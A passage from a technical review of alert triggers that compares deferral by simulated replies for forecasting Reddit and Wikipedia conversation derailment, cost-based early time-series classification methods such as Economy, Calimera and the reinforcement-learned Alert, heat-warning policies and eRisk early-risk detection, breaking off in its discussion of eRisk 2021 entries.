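Kim and colleagues give the scores for two discussions. Deferral helped in one about whether calling Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life "creepy" amounts to policing it, and led to a missed attack in one about whether humans can understand the Christian God.

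| Comment | DiCaprio: score | Calm replies | Religion: score | Calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.47 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Outcome | civil | | attack at comment 6 | |

The scores imply a cutoff between 0.59 and 0.65, which on its own would raise an alert at the third comment of both discussions. In the DiCaprio discussion, that comment comes from a newcomer who asks pointedly, "So what is your opinion?" Nine of the ten simulated replies are calm, so the monitor waits. The real reply is cool but civil, and the newcomer then explains that the question was fair and asked in good faith. The discussion ends without an attack, so deferring the alert prevents a false alarm.

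In the discussion about religion, the second speaker dismisses the first speaker's comment with an expletive, and a third speaker objects that this contributes nothing. Nine of the ten simulated replies are calm, and about half return to theology and ignore the objection. The real reply restates the argument in a milder tone but ends with a sarcastic "There, that better?" The score falls to 0.47. The third speaker answers that it is no better, and moderators removed the comment after that. The score never passes the cutoff again, so the monitor misses the attack.

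In both discussions, the simulation correctly predicted that the score would fall at the next comment. The second deferral was still wrong, because the attack came three comments later. Kim and colleagues point out that none of the simulated replies anticipated the sarcasm and the forecaster probably underrated it when it appeared.

No choice of L could have separated the two cases, because both had a score of 0.65 and nine calm replies when the monitor had to decide. A plain cutoff of 0.65 would have produced the same two verdicts as deferral. Judging whether simulation adds anything to a stricter cutoff therefore requires the results on the whole test set.

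### Results on Reddit discussions

Half of the roughly 4,000 test discussions ended in an attack. Kim and colleagues trained the forecaster five times from different random starting points (*seeds*) and averaged the results. The row on disagreement is not an average, because that rule needs all five forecasters at once.

| Rule | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
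| Deferral, eight or more calm replies | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Stricter cutoff with the same false alarm rate | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |
| Deferral at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Deferral when the five forecasters disagree | 70.9% | 33.2% | 75.0% |
| Average score of the simulated replies | 70.2% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Majority vote of the simulated replies | 70.0% | 36.9% | 76.7% |

Deferral removed about 150 false alarms and about 150 correct alerts, so accuracy did not change. The false alarm rate fell by 7.6 points and recall by 7.7. Deferral is more attractive where attacks are rare. Among 10,000 discussions of which 100 derail, the same reductions would mean about 750 fewer false alarms and eight more missed attacks. Deferral would then be worthwhile unless a missed attack did nearly 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

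A stricter cutoff offers much the same trade without any simulation. Kim and colleagues searched the test set for the cutoff that gives a false alarm rate of 26.7%, and its recall was 66.8%. Deferral therefore adds 1.6 points of recall at the same false alarm rate, or about 30 of the 2,000 attacks. Kim and colleagues call this cutoff an "oracle" because an operator can't tune a real monitor on test data. Tuning on test data is less of an advantage than the name suggests, because the classifier and the false alarm rate together almost completely determine the recall.

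They repeated the comparison for other values of L:

| Calm replies needed to defer | Deferral: false alarms | Deferral: recall | Cutoff: false alarms | Cutoff: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 51.3% | 16.6% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 58.5% | 20.2% | 56.2% |
| 6 | 23.3% | 63.2% | 22.9% | 60.7% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 72.5% |

Deferral was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the matched cutoff at every value of L from 1 to 9. These nine results are not independent, because they use the same forecasters and test discussions. The highest accuracy, 71.2%, came from the strictest version, which defers only if all ten replies are calm.

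The gain is uncertain because results varied between seeds. Across the five seeds, the standard deviation of recall was 4.6 points with deferral and 4.9 with the matched cutoff, about three times the gain of 1.6 points. Looking at recall alone overstates the uncertainty, because seeds with high recall tend to have high false alarm rates too. Accuracy takes both into account, and it rose by 0.9 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9. If the two rules had used separate sets of five seeds, this gain would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They shared the same seeds, so comparing them seed by seed would be a sharper test, but Kim and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations. The drop in false alarms compared with the original cutoff is much better established, at more than three standard errors by the same rough calculation.

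Comparison with random deferral shows that the simulated replies contain useful information. Random deferral holds back alerts at the same rate as the full rule, a rate Kim and colleagues estimated from the training data. It reduced recall about as much as the full rule did but lowered the false alarm rate by only 4.1 points. About 50% of the discussions in which the full rule removed the alert altogether were harmless, compared with 37% for random deferral and 45% for the stricter cutoff. The full rule was therefore clearly better than chance at selecting which alerts to remove, but only slightly better than raising the cutoff.

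Kim and colleagues also report that the score fell after 83.5% of deferrals, compared with 55.3% of the plain cutoff's alerts. The simulation is evidently good at predicting the forecaster's next score, but this is different from predicting the outcome, since about half of the discussions that lost their alert later derailed.

The two controls at the bottom of the first results table use the simulated replies in place of the current score, and both made false alarms slightly more common. Unlike deferral, they can add alerts. At the second comment of the DiCaprio discussion, the current score was still below the cutoff, but all ten simulated replies scored above it, so a majority vote at that cutoff would have raised a false alarm. Deferring when the forecasters disagree barely changed the results.

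Kim and colleagues compared the real replies after deferred alerts with those after alerts that the rule did not defer, to see what kind of recovery the rule predicts. Phrases such as "people like you" and "the fact that you" were more typical after alerts, and "would argue that" and "use the word" were more typical after deferrals. Kim and colleagues interpret the first group as accusation and the second as softening or clarification. The lists also contain phrases that fit neither description, such as "on the internet" and "in front of". When so many phrases are compared, some will stand out by chance, so the lists are weak evidence that the rule detects conciliation.

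### Results on Wikipedia discussions

On discussions between Wikipedia editors, a stricter cutoff tuned on the test set had a lower false alarm rate than deferral (33.5% versus 35.3%) and a higher recall (72.6% versus 71.6%). The plain cutoff had a false alarm rate of 36.7% and a recall of 75.4%.

The published figures for deferral are inconsistent. In a balanced test set, a false alarm rate of 35.3% and a recall of 71.6% give an accuracy of about 68.2%, but Kim and colleagues report 69.2%. They may have swapped deferral's false alarm rate with the 33.6% they list for random deferral. With a rate of 33.6%, deferral's other figures would nearly fit and its false alarm rate would match the tuned cutoff's, but the tuned cutoff would still have a recall one point higher.

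Kim and colleagues expected deferral to do little on the Wikipedia dataset because its creators excluded discussions with rude, insulting or disrespectful comments before the final turn. Few of the remaining discussions become heated and then cool down, so few false alarms are of the kind deferral is meant to remove. Forecast recovery in the benchmark was close to zero on Wikipedia but positive for every model on Reddit, which supports this explanation.

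Alternatively, deferral may have little advantage anywhere, and the gain on Reddit may have been partly luck. The Wikipedia collection is too small to settle this. It has only 4,188 discussions, so if a fifth were used for testing, one point of recall is about four discussions. An operator considering deferral could first check how many of the monitor's false alarms occur in discussions that later calm down. If few do, a stricter cutoff is the simpler choice.

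One of the Wikipedia discussions also shows that simulated replies can be too friendly. An editor deletes another editor's section on Kepler's third law and adds "I hope you won't take this as confrontational". The score passes the cutoff, but all ten simulated replies are friendly, and most of them thank the editor or say that they took no offence. The real reply was civil, but its author conceded only one point and disputed the rest. Deferring was right in this case. However, if simulated replies are more agreeable than real ones, the monitor will defer too often, and it might wrongly defer an alert on a hostile comment that ends with a polite phrase.

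### Earlier uses of generated replies

Earlier work had linked forecasting with text generation. In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT on a network designed to generate the next comment. They replaced the part that writes text with one that predicts derailment, so the finished model produces only a score. In 2025, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan used generated continuations to forecast, and the two controls that forecast from simulated replies follow their work. Their forecaster always made its prediction just before the final comment, so it needed no trigger.

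The closest predecessor comes from crisis counselling by text message. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, looked for *pivotal* moments, at which the counsellor's next reply could change the outcome of the session. Whenever a counsellor was about to reply, they had a language model write ten possible replies. A second model then estimated, for each one, the probability that the person in crisis would eventually abandon the session. The more these ten probabilities vary, the more pivotal the moment:

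PIV(t) = Var[ P(abandoned | conversation so far, simulated reply) ]

The researchers had no labels for pivotal moments, so they tested the measure against how long counsellors took to reply. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds at the tenth of moments ranked most pivotal and 94.5 seconds at the tenth ranked least pivotal, although their replies were not longer. Response time had no such relationship with how much the simulated replies differed in content. A question such as "What is your name?" has many possible answers, but none of them matters much to the outcome. One of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of moments and agreed with the measure on 16.

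Nguyen and colleagues measure how much simulated replies disagree, while the deferral rule counts how many are calm, so the two methods can lead to opposite decisions. If five replies would lower the score to 0.2 and five would raise it to 0.9, the next comment is likely to show whether the conversation is recovering, and waiting for it is very useful. The deferral rule alerts at once, however, because only five replies are calm. If all ten replies would lower the score to 0.5, the rule waits, even though the simulation suggests that the next comment will reveal little that the monitor can't already predict.

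Waiting in the second case makes sense only if the current score is wrong, because an accurate score equals the average of the scores that may follow it. In the discussion about religion, the current score was 0.65 but the ten simulated scores averaged 0.50, so either the forecaster's score was too high or the simulated replies were too optimistic. The rule in effect uses the simulation to check the current score, not to estimate what the monitor would gain by waiting. This check may be useful if, as Kim and colleagues argue, the forecaster's training has biased it towards detecting immediate tension. Kim and colleagues tested deferring when the five forecasters disagreed, but did not test deferring when the simulated replies disagreed.

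### The cost of simulation and its short reach

Simulation takes far more computation than a fixed cutoff. A language model needs one pass for each token it writes, so ten comments of 100 tokens each take 1,000 passes, and the forecaster then scores ten more versions of the discussion. The monitor runs the simulation only when the score passes the cutoff, but with the cutoff used here that happens at least once in about a third of harmless discussions. On a forum, where people may take minutes to reply, the delay hardly matters and the main drawback is the extra computation. A chatbot's user would have to wait for the simulation to finish, unless the reply went out before the monitor had decided.

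A forecaster can also predict later turns without generating any replies. Lin and colleagues trained one on chatbot conversations to estimate the probabilities that the first safety violation will come in one turn, two turns, three turns, or later. The system adds the first three probabilities and raises an alert if the sum crosses a fixed cutoff. The forecaster added an average of 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the chatbots' response time. Because the two teams used different data and predicted different events, their results don't show which approach forecasts better.

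When Lin and colleagues extended the forecast from one turn to three, recall rose from 83.3% to 88.3% and the false alarm rate fell from 18.2% to 12.3%, even though the exact turn of the violation became harder to predict. This is indirect evidence that a one-turn simulation is too short. In the discussion about religion, for example, the simulator would have had to look three comments ahead to reach the attack.

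Kim and colleagues simulated only one comment ahead because looking further takes much more computation. If each of ten simulated replies leads to ten more, looking two comments ahead takes 110 generated comments, and looking three ahead takes 1,110. Generating ten separate continuations of three comments each would take only 30, but each would follow a single path. Kim and colleagues leave full continuations of this kind to future work. Longer simulations would also depend more on the simulator, because it would be replying to its own earlier comments.

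*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes robot controllers that calculate whether an action could lead to a collision several steps later and, if so, intervene even when the next step looks harmless. Many guardrails for language models judge only one step at a time. The deferral rule does look ahead, but only to delay alerts, not to raise them earlier as a robot controller would.

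Kim and colleagues suggest that a future trigger could both defer alerts and raise them before the score reaches the cutoff if the simulated replies escalate. Their two examples show why this is difficult. At the second comment of each discussion, the score was 0.59, just below the cutoff, and at least nine of the ten simulated replies scored above it. An early alert would have caught the attack in the discussion about religion but been a false alarm in the one about DiCaprio.

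Kim and colleagues specified the deferral rule by hand, including the number of replies, the limit of seven and the delay of one comment. They also kept the cutoff chosen for use without deferral. Deferral can only remove alerts, so a lower cutoff might work better with it and recover some of the lost recall, but they did not test this. The rule also does not account for how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, or for the risk that the attack will come in the very next comment. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards and penalties its decisions bring, could produce a policy for these choices from training data, but leave this to future work.

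## Triggers fitted to the cost of errors and delay

Researchers in early time-series classification have spent about a decade building triggers that weigh the cost of a wrong answer against the cost of a late one. They have also run the most controlled comparisons of triggers, because they can test many triggers on the same classifier's scores. Their programs must assign a class to every series, including harmless ones, so their triggers decide when to call a series harmful or harmless, whereas a monitor's trigger only decides when to alert.

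### Average cost

Each answer has two costs. The misclassification cost C_m(ŷ | y) depends on the class the program named, ŷ, and the true class, y. The delay cost C_d(t) depends on the step t at which it answered, and usually grows with t. The *average cost* over N series is

AvgCost = (1/N) · Σ [ C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t) ]

In the simplest version, every error costs 1 and the delay cost rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the length of the series. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

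α × share of wrong answers + (1 − α) × average share of the series read

With α = 0.8, a correct answer halfway through costs 0.1, a correct answer at the end costs 0.2, and a wrong answer halfway through costs 0.9. Waiting from the halfway point to the end therefore lowers the expected cost if it reduces the chance of an error by more than 12.5 percentage points.

Renault and colleagues argue that researchers should judge every trigger by its average cost, since this is what its user will incur. Many earlier studies used other measures, such as the harmonic mean of accuracy and earliness, which doesn't include a user's own costs. But average cost doesn't limit either kind of error separately. Two triggers can have the same average cost and very different false alarm rates, so an operator who may flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations has to impose that limit as well.

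### From a cutoff to a forecast of costs

The simplest trigger in these comparisons is a tuned cutoff. It issues a prediction as soon as the probability of the most likely class exceeds a fixed value, which the developer chooses to minimize average cost on training data.

*Stopping Rule* adds the time. It answers when

γ₁ · p₁ + γ₂ · p₂ + γ₃ · t/T > 0

where p₁ is the probability of the likeliest class, p₂ is its lead over the second likeliest, and t/T is the share of the series read so far. The developer tries many combinations of the three weights and keeps the one with the lowest average cost.

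With only two classes, p₂ equals 2p₁ − 1 and adds no information, so the formula reduces to a cutoff that moves in a straight line. Weights of −0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, give the rule

p₁ > 0.9 − 0.3 · t/T

which demands a probability of 0.9 at the start and 0.6 at the end. The sequential tests with deadlines described earlier have cutoffs that fall in a similar way, though Stopping Rule learns the slope from data.

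*Economy* estimates the expected cost of answering now and at each later step, and answers when the cost of answering now is the lowest. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) describes a version that sorts the classifier's scores at each step into a few groups and uses training series to estimate how often each group's answers are wrong and how often a series moves from one group to another at the next step. In the paper's illustration, a series now in the second of five groups has chances of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 of being in groups 1 to 5 at the next step.

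Suppose the series is network traffic, and the program must classify it as an attack or harmless by step 7. It is now at step 4. An error costs 1 and each step costs 0.05. In the current group, 37% of the training series were attacks, so the best answer now is "harmless", with an expected error cost of 0.37. The table combines the paper's probabilities with invented attack rates for step 5.

| Group at step 5 | Chance | Share of attacks | Expected error cost |
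|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |

Weighting the last column by the chances gives an expected error cost of 0.225 at step 5. Economy repeats this calculation for the remaining steps (the figures for steps 6 and 7 are also invented) and adds the cost of delay.

| Answer at step | Expected error cost | Delay cost | Total |
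|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (now) | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 6 | 0.185 | 0.30 | 0.485 |
| 7 | 0.165 | 0.35 | 0.515 |

Step 5 has the lowest expected cost, so Economy waits. At step 5 it repeats the calculation with the data received so far. If the series is now in group 4, answering costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the forecast cost is 0.52 for step 6 and higher for later steps, Economy outputs "attack". In group 3, answering costs 0.65, so a forecast of 0.60 for step 6 would be a reason to wait again.

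The same reasoning applied to conversations A and B earlier, where a score of 0.7 justified an alert in one and waiting in the other. Economy estimates from data how informative the next step is likely to be. It also adjusts to new costs without retraining. If each step cost 0.20, answering now would cost 1.17 and answering at step 5 would cost 1.225, so Economy would answer at once.

The forecast for step 5 assumes that the program will answer there whatever it sees. In fact it can wait again in group 3, which saves 0.05 in 30% of cases and lowers the expected cost of waiting from 0.475 to 0.46. *Calimera* takes this option into account. It starts from the last step and works backwards, fitting at each step a regression that predicts

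lowest cost still achievable later − cost of answering now

If the result is positive, the program answers. In the example it is about 0.46 − 0.57 = −0.11, so the program waits. Calimera forecasts only the gain or loss from waiting, not the scores.

### The benchmark

Renault and colleagues compared these triggers on the same classifiers. For each dataset, they trained twenty classifiers, one for the first 5% of the series, one for the first 10%, and so on, and calibrated their scores. They count nine published triggers but list only eight, two of which are versions of Teaser. The three baselines were the tuned cutoff, a rule that always answers at the first step, and a rule that always waits for the full series.

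Renault and colleagues used 77 datasets from a standard archive and a second collection of 34, several of which are also among the 77. The archive's creators had rescaled most of its series so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over its full length. A program that sees little variation in the first half of such a series could infer that the second half will vary more, which it couldn't know in real use. The second collection avoids this flaw. When the researchers rescaled it in the same way, the ranking of the triggers hardly changed, so the flaw probably didn't distort the comparison much.

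| Costs | Datasets | Best triggers | Tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, linear delay | 77 standard | Stopping Rule, cutoff, Economy, Calimera | in the top group |
| Equal errors, linear delay | second collection | much the same ranking, with a larger top group at some weights | still competitive |
| Misses 100 times as costly, exponential delay | second collection | Economy, closely followed by Stopping Rule | below the top group |
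| Misses 100 times as costly, exponential delay | 77 standard | Calimera | behind Calimera |

With equal error costs and linear delay, the tuned cutoff was one of four triggers that significantly outperformed the rest, and it did well at almost every weight α. At seven of the ten weights, most of the published triggers, including many more elaborate than the tuned cutoff, did worse than two rules that ignore the data and always answer at the start or always at the end of the series. ECTS and ECDIRE, two triggers that ignored the costs, answered about halfway through the series at every weight.

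Teaser and ECEC, two triggers outside the top group, use earlier predictions. Teaser waits for several reliable predictions in a row, much like the persistence rules described earlier, and ECEC combines the confidence of successive predictions. Earlier predictions may add little because each classifier in the benchmark already takes the whole series so far as input.

The second set of costs represents detecting rare faults or emergencies. A missed anomaly cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the delay cost grew exponentially. Before weighting, it rose from 1 at the start to 10 at the halfway point and 100 at the end. Renault and colleagues also adjusted the second collection so that the rarer class made up 20% of each dataset.

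Economy then had the best average rank. Stopping Rule came close, and matched or beat it when the weight on delay was low. The cutoff was no longer in the top group but still did better than Renault and colleagues expected from a trigger that doesn't look ahead. They explain that the delay cost rose steeply only after about 60% of the series, and by then the classifier's confidence had usually reached the cutoff and triggered a prediction.

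Economy's lead depended on the datasets as well as the costs, since Calimera beat every other trigger when the same costs applied to the 77 standard datasets. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that looking ahead can help when costs are very unequal, but weak evidence for preferring Economy or Calimera over the other. Stopping Rule also did well, even though it makes no forecast. Most datasets in the second collection have two classes, for which Stopping Rule is a sloping cutoff, so letting the cutoff change over time may provide much of the benefit.

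The benchmark's cutoff also differs from a monitor's because it applies the same value to both classes and always predicts the likelier one. When a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, Elkan's rule predicts an anomaly at any probability above 1/101, or about 0.01. The benchmark's classifiers didn't use this weighting to choose a class, so a trigger could reduce misses only through better timing of the prediction. The experiment didn't test the obvious alternative for a monitor, a cutoff on the probability of harm alone, set low because misses are much worse than false alarms.

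Renault and colleagues also repeated the comparison without calibrating the scores. They describe the effect on the cutoff as mild in the main text, but report in the appendix that both Calimera and the cutoff did significantly worse with uncalibrated scores when α was 0.8. Calimera needs accurate probabilities to estimate costs, while the cutoff needs scores that mean the same thing at every step, which twenty separately trained classifiers don't provide by themselves. Changing the type of classifier made less difference, and the order of the triggers stayed much the same with two other types.

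### Learning when to wait

Researchers designed the form of each of these triggers, even when they fitted its numbers to data. *Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to fit the whole decision, while keeping the classifier fixed. Its trigger, also called Alert, chooses to "wait" or "answer" at each step. The trigger's *state* is the information it receives before choosing, such as the probability of the most likely class.

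The reward is the negative of the cost. Waiting earns a small penalty equal to the increase in the delay cost, and answering earns that penalty minus the cost of any error. If each step costs 0.05 and the program answers wrongly at step 4, the rewards are

−0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 − (0.05 + 1) = −1.20

which is exactly the cost of a wrong answer at step 4. A trigger that maximises its total reward therefore minimises average cost.

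Alert can learn from recorded data, whereas many reinforcement learning programs have to try an action to find out what it leads to. Alert can do this because a complete series shows what the classifier would have predicted at every step. Renault and colleagues divide each series into twenty steps and simulate both actions at each one, so 1,000 training series yield 40,000 examples. This *exhaustive* collection includes actions that no earlier trigger would have chosen.

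A small neural network then estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. For "answer", the training target is the reward itself. For "wait", it is

r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for waiting, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the two actions a′. The equation behind Shiryaev's rule has the same form, but it starts from known probabilities, whereas Alert learns from examples.

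Taking a maximum over noisy estimates tends to overstate the value of future steps. Suppose that waiting and answering at the next step are both worth −0.5, but the network estimates them at −0.4 and −0.6. The maximum is −0.4, so waiting now looks better than it is, and the trigger may wait too long. *Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by using one network to select the action and a copy that changes more slowly to estimate its value. If the copy's estimate for the selected action is −0.52, the target uses −0.52 instead of −0.4, which avoids most of the error.

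Training for too long can still fit the network to chance patterns in the data. Renault and colleagues therefore train it on several splits of the training data and regularly run each trigger, step by step, on the held-out part. They find the training length with the lowest average cost across the splits, then keep the best network trained for that long.

### What the learned trigger gained

Renault and colleagues tested Alert on 30 datasets, mainly with the unequal error costs and exponential delay from the benchmark. They first gave it the same inputs as each of four established triggers. With few inputs, the learned version often did worse than the hand-designed one. Economy's cost was significantly lower than its learned counterpart's at six of the eleven weights, and at α = 0.8 it was lower on almost 85% of the datasets. Calimera, which uses more inputs, never differed significantly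 from its learned counterpart.

The comparison with Economy was uneven because only Economy took time into account. Economy estimates separate error rates and transitions for each step, while its learned counterpart received only the group into which the current score fell. When Renault and colleagues later removed one input at a time from a richer version of Alert, removing the time hurt performance most. Economy's advantage may therefore come as much from having the time as from its design.

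The richer version, *Alert+*, receives five inputs: the most likely class, its probability, its lead over the second most likely class, the group its score falls into and the time. It had the best average rank across the settings tested. When the weight on errors was 0.6 or more, its costs were significantly lower than those of the cutoff, Stopping Rule, Economy and Calimera, with p-values of at most 0.016. It tended to answer later than the others, but the errors it avoided usually outweighed the extra delay. When delay was penalized very heavily, the triggers differed little because they all answered early.

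When all errors cost the same and the cost of delay rose linearly, no two triggers differed significantly. Results had been much the same for the top group in the benchmark. The gains from a learned trigger therefore seem to depend on how the costs are structured, and a developer with simple costs may gain nothing from one.

Giving the trigger more inputs didn't always help. Adding the full series to Alert+ made the results worse at every weight, and adding twenty random numbers made them worse still. The classifier has already extracted most of what is useful from the series, so the irrelevant detail in the raw data may hurt the trigger more than the remaining information helps.

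To see how much of the gain came from better inputs, Renault and colleagues gave Calimera the same five inputs. Its average rank improved but generally remained worse than that of Alert+, significantly so for weights from 0.6 to 0.8. The inputs therefore explain much of the advantage, though apparently not all of it. As Renault and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the triggers also differ in what they optimise and in the kind of model they fit. A neural network trained without reinforcement learning might do as well.

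Training Alert+ took a median of 123 seconds per dataset, compared with 0.05 seconds for tuning the cutoff. Once trained, it was about as fast as the other triggers. Most operators can easily spare two minutes. The need for labelled data is a greater burden, because training requires complete series with known outcomes. Half of the training data went to the trigger and couldn't be used to train the classifier.

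### When costs or data change

A trigger fitted to one set of costs may work poorly under another. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* tests this on synthetic data by changing the weight on errors after training, in one case from 0.8 to 0.4, while keeping the classifier the same. Economy only needed the new costs as input, which it received one step late. Alert and a neural-network version of Calimera kept learning from the costs of new cases. These three came closest to matching a cutoff retrained at every step on the true costs, which no operator could do. A cutoff chosen by its average cost over all past cases adapted poorly, but it adapted much better when recent cases had more weight.

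In another test, the costs of some errors varied at random from case to case. The cutoffs and Economy did about equally well, and both did worse than Alert and Calimera. Economy assumes that the next case will have costs similar to the last, so it had no advantage over the cutoffs here.

The data can change too. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026) gives the example of toxic posts on social media, whose nature can change during an election. In one of the paper's tests on synthetic series, the pattern that identifies the class moved suddenly from the first quarter of the series to the last. The table gives the total cost over 100 rounds for this test and for one in which the researchers repeatedly changed which patterns belonged to which class.

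| System | Pattern moves | Classes change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained, Alert trigger fixed | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Classifier and Alert trigger retrained | 23.3 | 30.9 |
| One network for both tasks, trained by reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 33.0 |

Retraining only the classifier can leave the trigger firing at the wrong time. The cost of 31.1 varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 11, because the fixed trigger sometimes failed badly. Learning classification and triggering in one network worked best when the pattern moved, but gave no advantage when the classes changed. Over time, the network also began to trigger too early.

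The comparison somewhat favours the single network because it updated after every round, while the separate classifier and trigger were retrained only every twenty rounds and divided the new data between them. The results therefore support updating the trigger along with the classifier more strongly than they support merging the two.

### What carries over to conversations

Whatever the type of data, a developer who compares triggers should calibrate the scores and tune the plain cutoff to the same costs as the other triggers. The number of turns so far is also worth trying as an input, since it was the most useful one for Alert+.

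Economy's forecasts and Stopping Rule's t/T depend on a known deadline, which conversations lack. A developer could use the number of turns instead and forecast only the next few. Economy's table of possible next groups would then need two more outcomes, one for a conversation that ends peacefully and one for an attack. The benchmark doesn't test such a version.

Delay also differs in monitoring because waiting does harm only when a conversation is harmful. In early classification, every series adds to the delay cost until the program answers, so classifying harmless series early lowers the cost. Suppose a monitor's trigger were fitted the same way, with the same delay cost for every turn. If one conversation in 100 is harmful, and harmful and harmless conversations are equally long, about 99% of the delay cost comes from harmless conversations. A trigger fitted to this average would learn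 mainly to clear conversations quickly.

A better cost function would penalise delay only when the conversation is harmful and count an alert after the attack as a miss. Renault and colleagues recognise that the delay cost depends on the true class in many applications, but they leave such costs out of their benchmark, for future work. Some existing methods would need changes to handle them.

Datasets for early classification also rest on the assumption that an answer has no effect on the rest of the series. That holds for temperature readings, but a user may rephrase a request or leave after a warning. Renault and colleagues mention a similar problem with a self-driving car that predicts a collision and brakes, which prevents the collision. Alert's exhaustive training data must come from conversations that ran to the end without intervention. An operator can collect these before switching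 the monitor on, or by running it silently, though letting dangerous conversations continue to collect data may be unacceptable.

A trigger that keeps learning in service has the same problem. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* distinguishes methods by the data they need after answering. The cutoff method that compares all candidate values and the neural-network version of Calimera both need the rest of the series, which doesn't exist if an alert stops the conversation. The Alert method can learn from the turns up to its own decision, but it still needs feedback on whether the decision was right. The operator may never be able to provide that feedback when a chatbot refuses to continue.

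### Heat alerts and a limited budget

Each public heat warning can make later ones less effective, which early classification doesn't account for. People may stop paying attention, and a city can't open its cooling centres every day. Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned policies with simple rules in 30 US counties. In each county and summer, a policy could issue only as many alerts as the National Weather Service had issued. A moderation team that can review only a few conversations a day has a similar limit.

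They tested the policies in a simulation that combined real weather with a statistical model, fitted to Medicare records, of how heat and alerts affect hospital admissions. The learned policies received the day's heat relative to the county's usual range, the date, recent alerts and the number of alerts left. The table gives the median difference in reward between the policies and the Weather Service's own decisions, measured on summers not used in training. A positive figure means fewer admissions.

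| Policy | Median difference |
|---|---|
| General guideline: alert at 100°F in the north, 105°F in the south | −0.286 |
| Four reinforcement learning algorithms, unrestricted | −0.123 to −0.063 |
| Always alert above a cutoff tuned for the county, until the alerts run out | +0.030 |
| The same four algorithms, restricted to days above a tuned cutoff | +0.030 to +0.042 |

The unrestricted algorithms used too many alerts early in the summer. Forbidding them to issue alerts below a tuned cutoff fixed much of this, but the cutoff alone did nearly as well. One of the restricted algorithms, a basic form of the Q-learning used in Alert, behaved almost exactly like the cutoff alone. Tuning the cutoff for each county gained 0.316 over the general guideline, and the best learned policy added only another 0.012.

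Even that small gain is uncertain. The best learned policy's results varied more between counties than the simple rule's did, and the simple rule scored slightly higher on a rank-based test of improvement over the Weather Service. Considine and colleagues estimate that using the best learned policy nationwide would prevent 222 admissions a year among Medicare patients, but the 95% interval runs from 491 more admissions to 1,131 fewer.

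The learned policy did best in counties where few alerts were available, the benefit of an alert varied widely from day to day, and heat waves were long. During a long heat wave, the simple rule issues an alert every day until it runs out, while the learned policy tends to issue alerts in shorter runs. It can do this because its inputs include recent alerts and the number of alerts remaining, which a cutoff on the day's heat ignores.

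## Learned policies on conversations and user histories

The longest series of tests of triggers on text comes from eRisk, a yearly competition in which programs look for early signs of depression, self-harm, anorexia or gambling addiction in social media posts. eRisk programs decide only when to alert, while some newer chatbot monitors also learn which action to take, such as asking the user a question instead of refusing.

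### Measuring late alerts

An eRisk server releases each user's posts in chronological order. After each post, the program either waits for the next one or issues an alert, which is final. The organisers measure delay separately because there is no event, like a personal attack in a forum quarrel, after which an alert is useless.

Their older measure, ERDE (early risk detection error), gives every user a cost. A miss costs 1, a false alarm costs a fixed amount, and a correct alert after k posts costs

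1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − θ))

where θ is the number of posts at which the cost reaches one half. The cost rises very steeply around that point. With θ = 5, a correct alert costs 0.12 at post 3 but 0.998 at post 11, practically as much as a miss. With θ = 50, an alert at post 11 costs almost nothing. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021*, criticise this steepness and find ERDE hard to interpret.

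They add a second measure, *F-latency*, which multiplies F1 by a factor for speed:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 · (k − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty of the correct alerts

F-latency = F1 × speed

An alert at the first post carries no penalty. If the median correct alert comes at post 11, the speed is 0.961, so waiting ten posts lowers the result by only about 4%. The speed doesn't fall to 0.5 until about post 142. Such a mild penalty favours cautious triggers. This may suit users who post for years, but the penalty would have little effect in a quarrel of ten comments.

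### Hand-set and learned policies in 2021

*UNSL at eRisk 2021* (Loyola, Burdisso and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct comparison of triggers at eRisk. The team, from the National University of San Luis in Argentina, entered three kinds of trigger.

The first alerts when the score exceeds a fixed cutoff and the program has read more than a set number of posts. The team chose both numbers to get the best F-latency on its own data.

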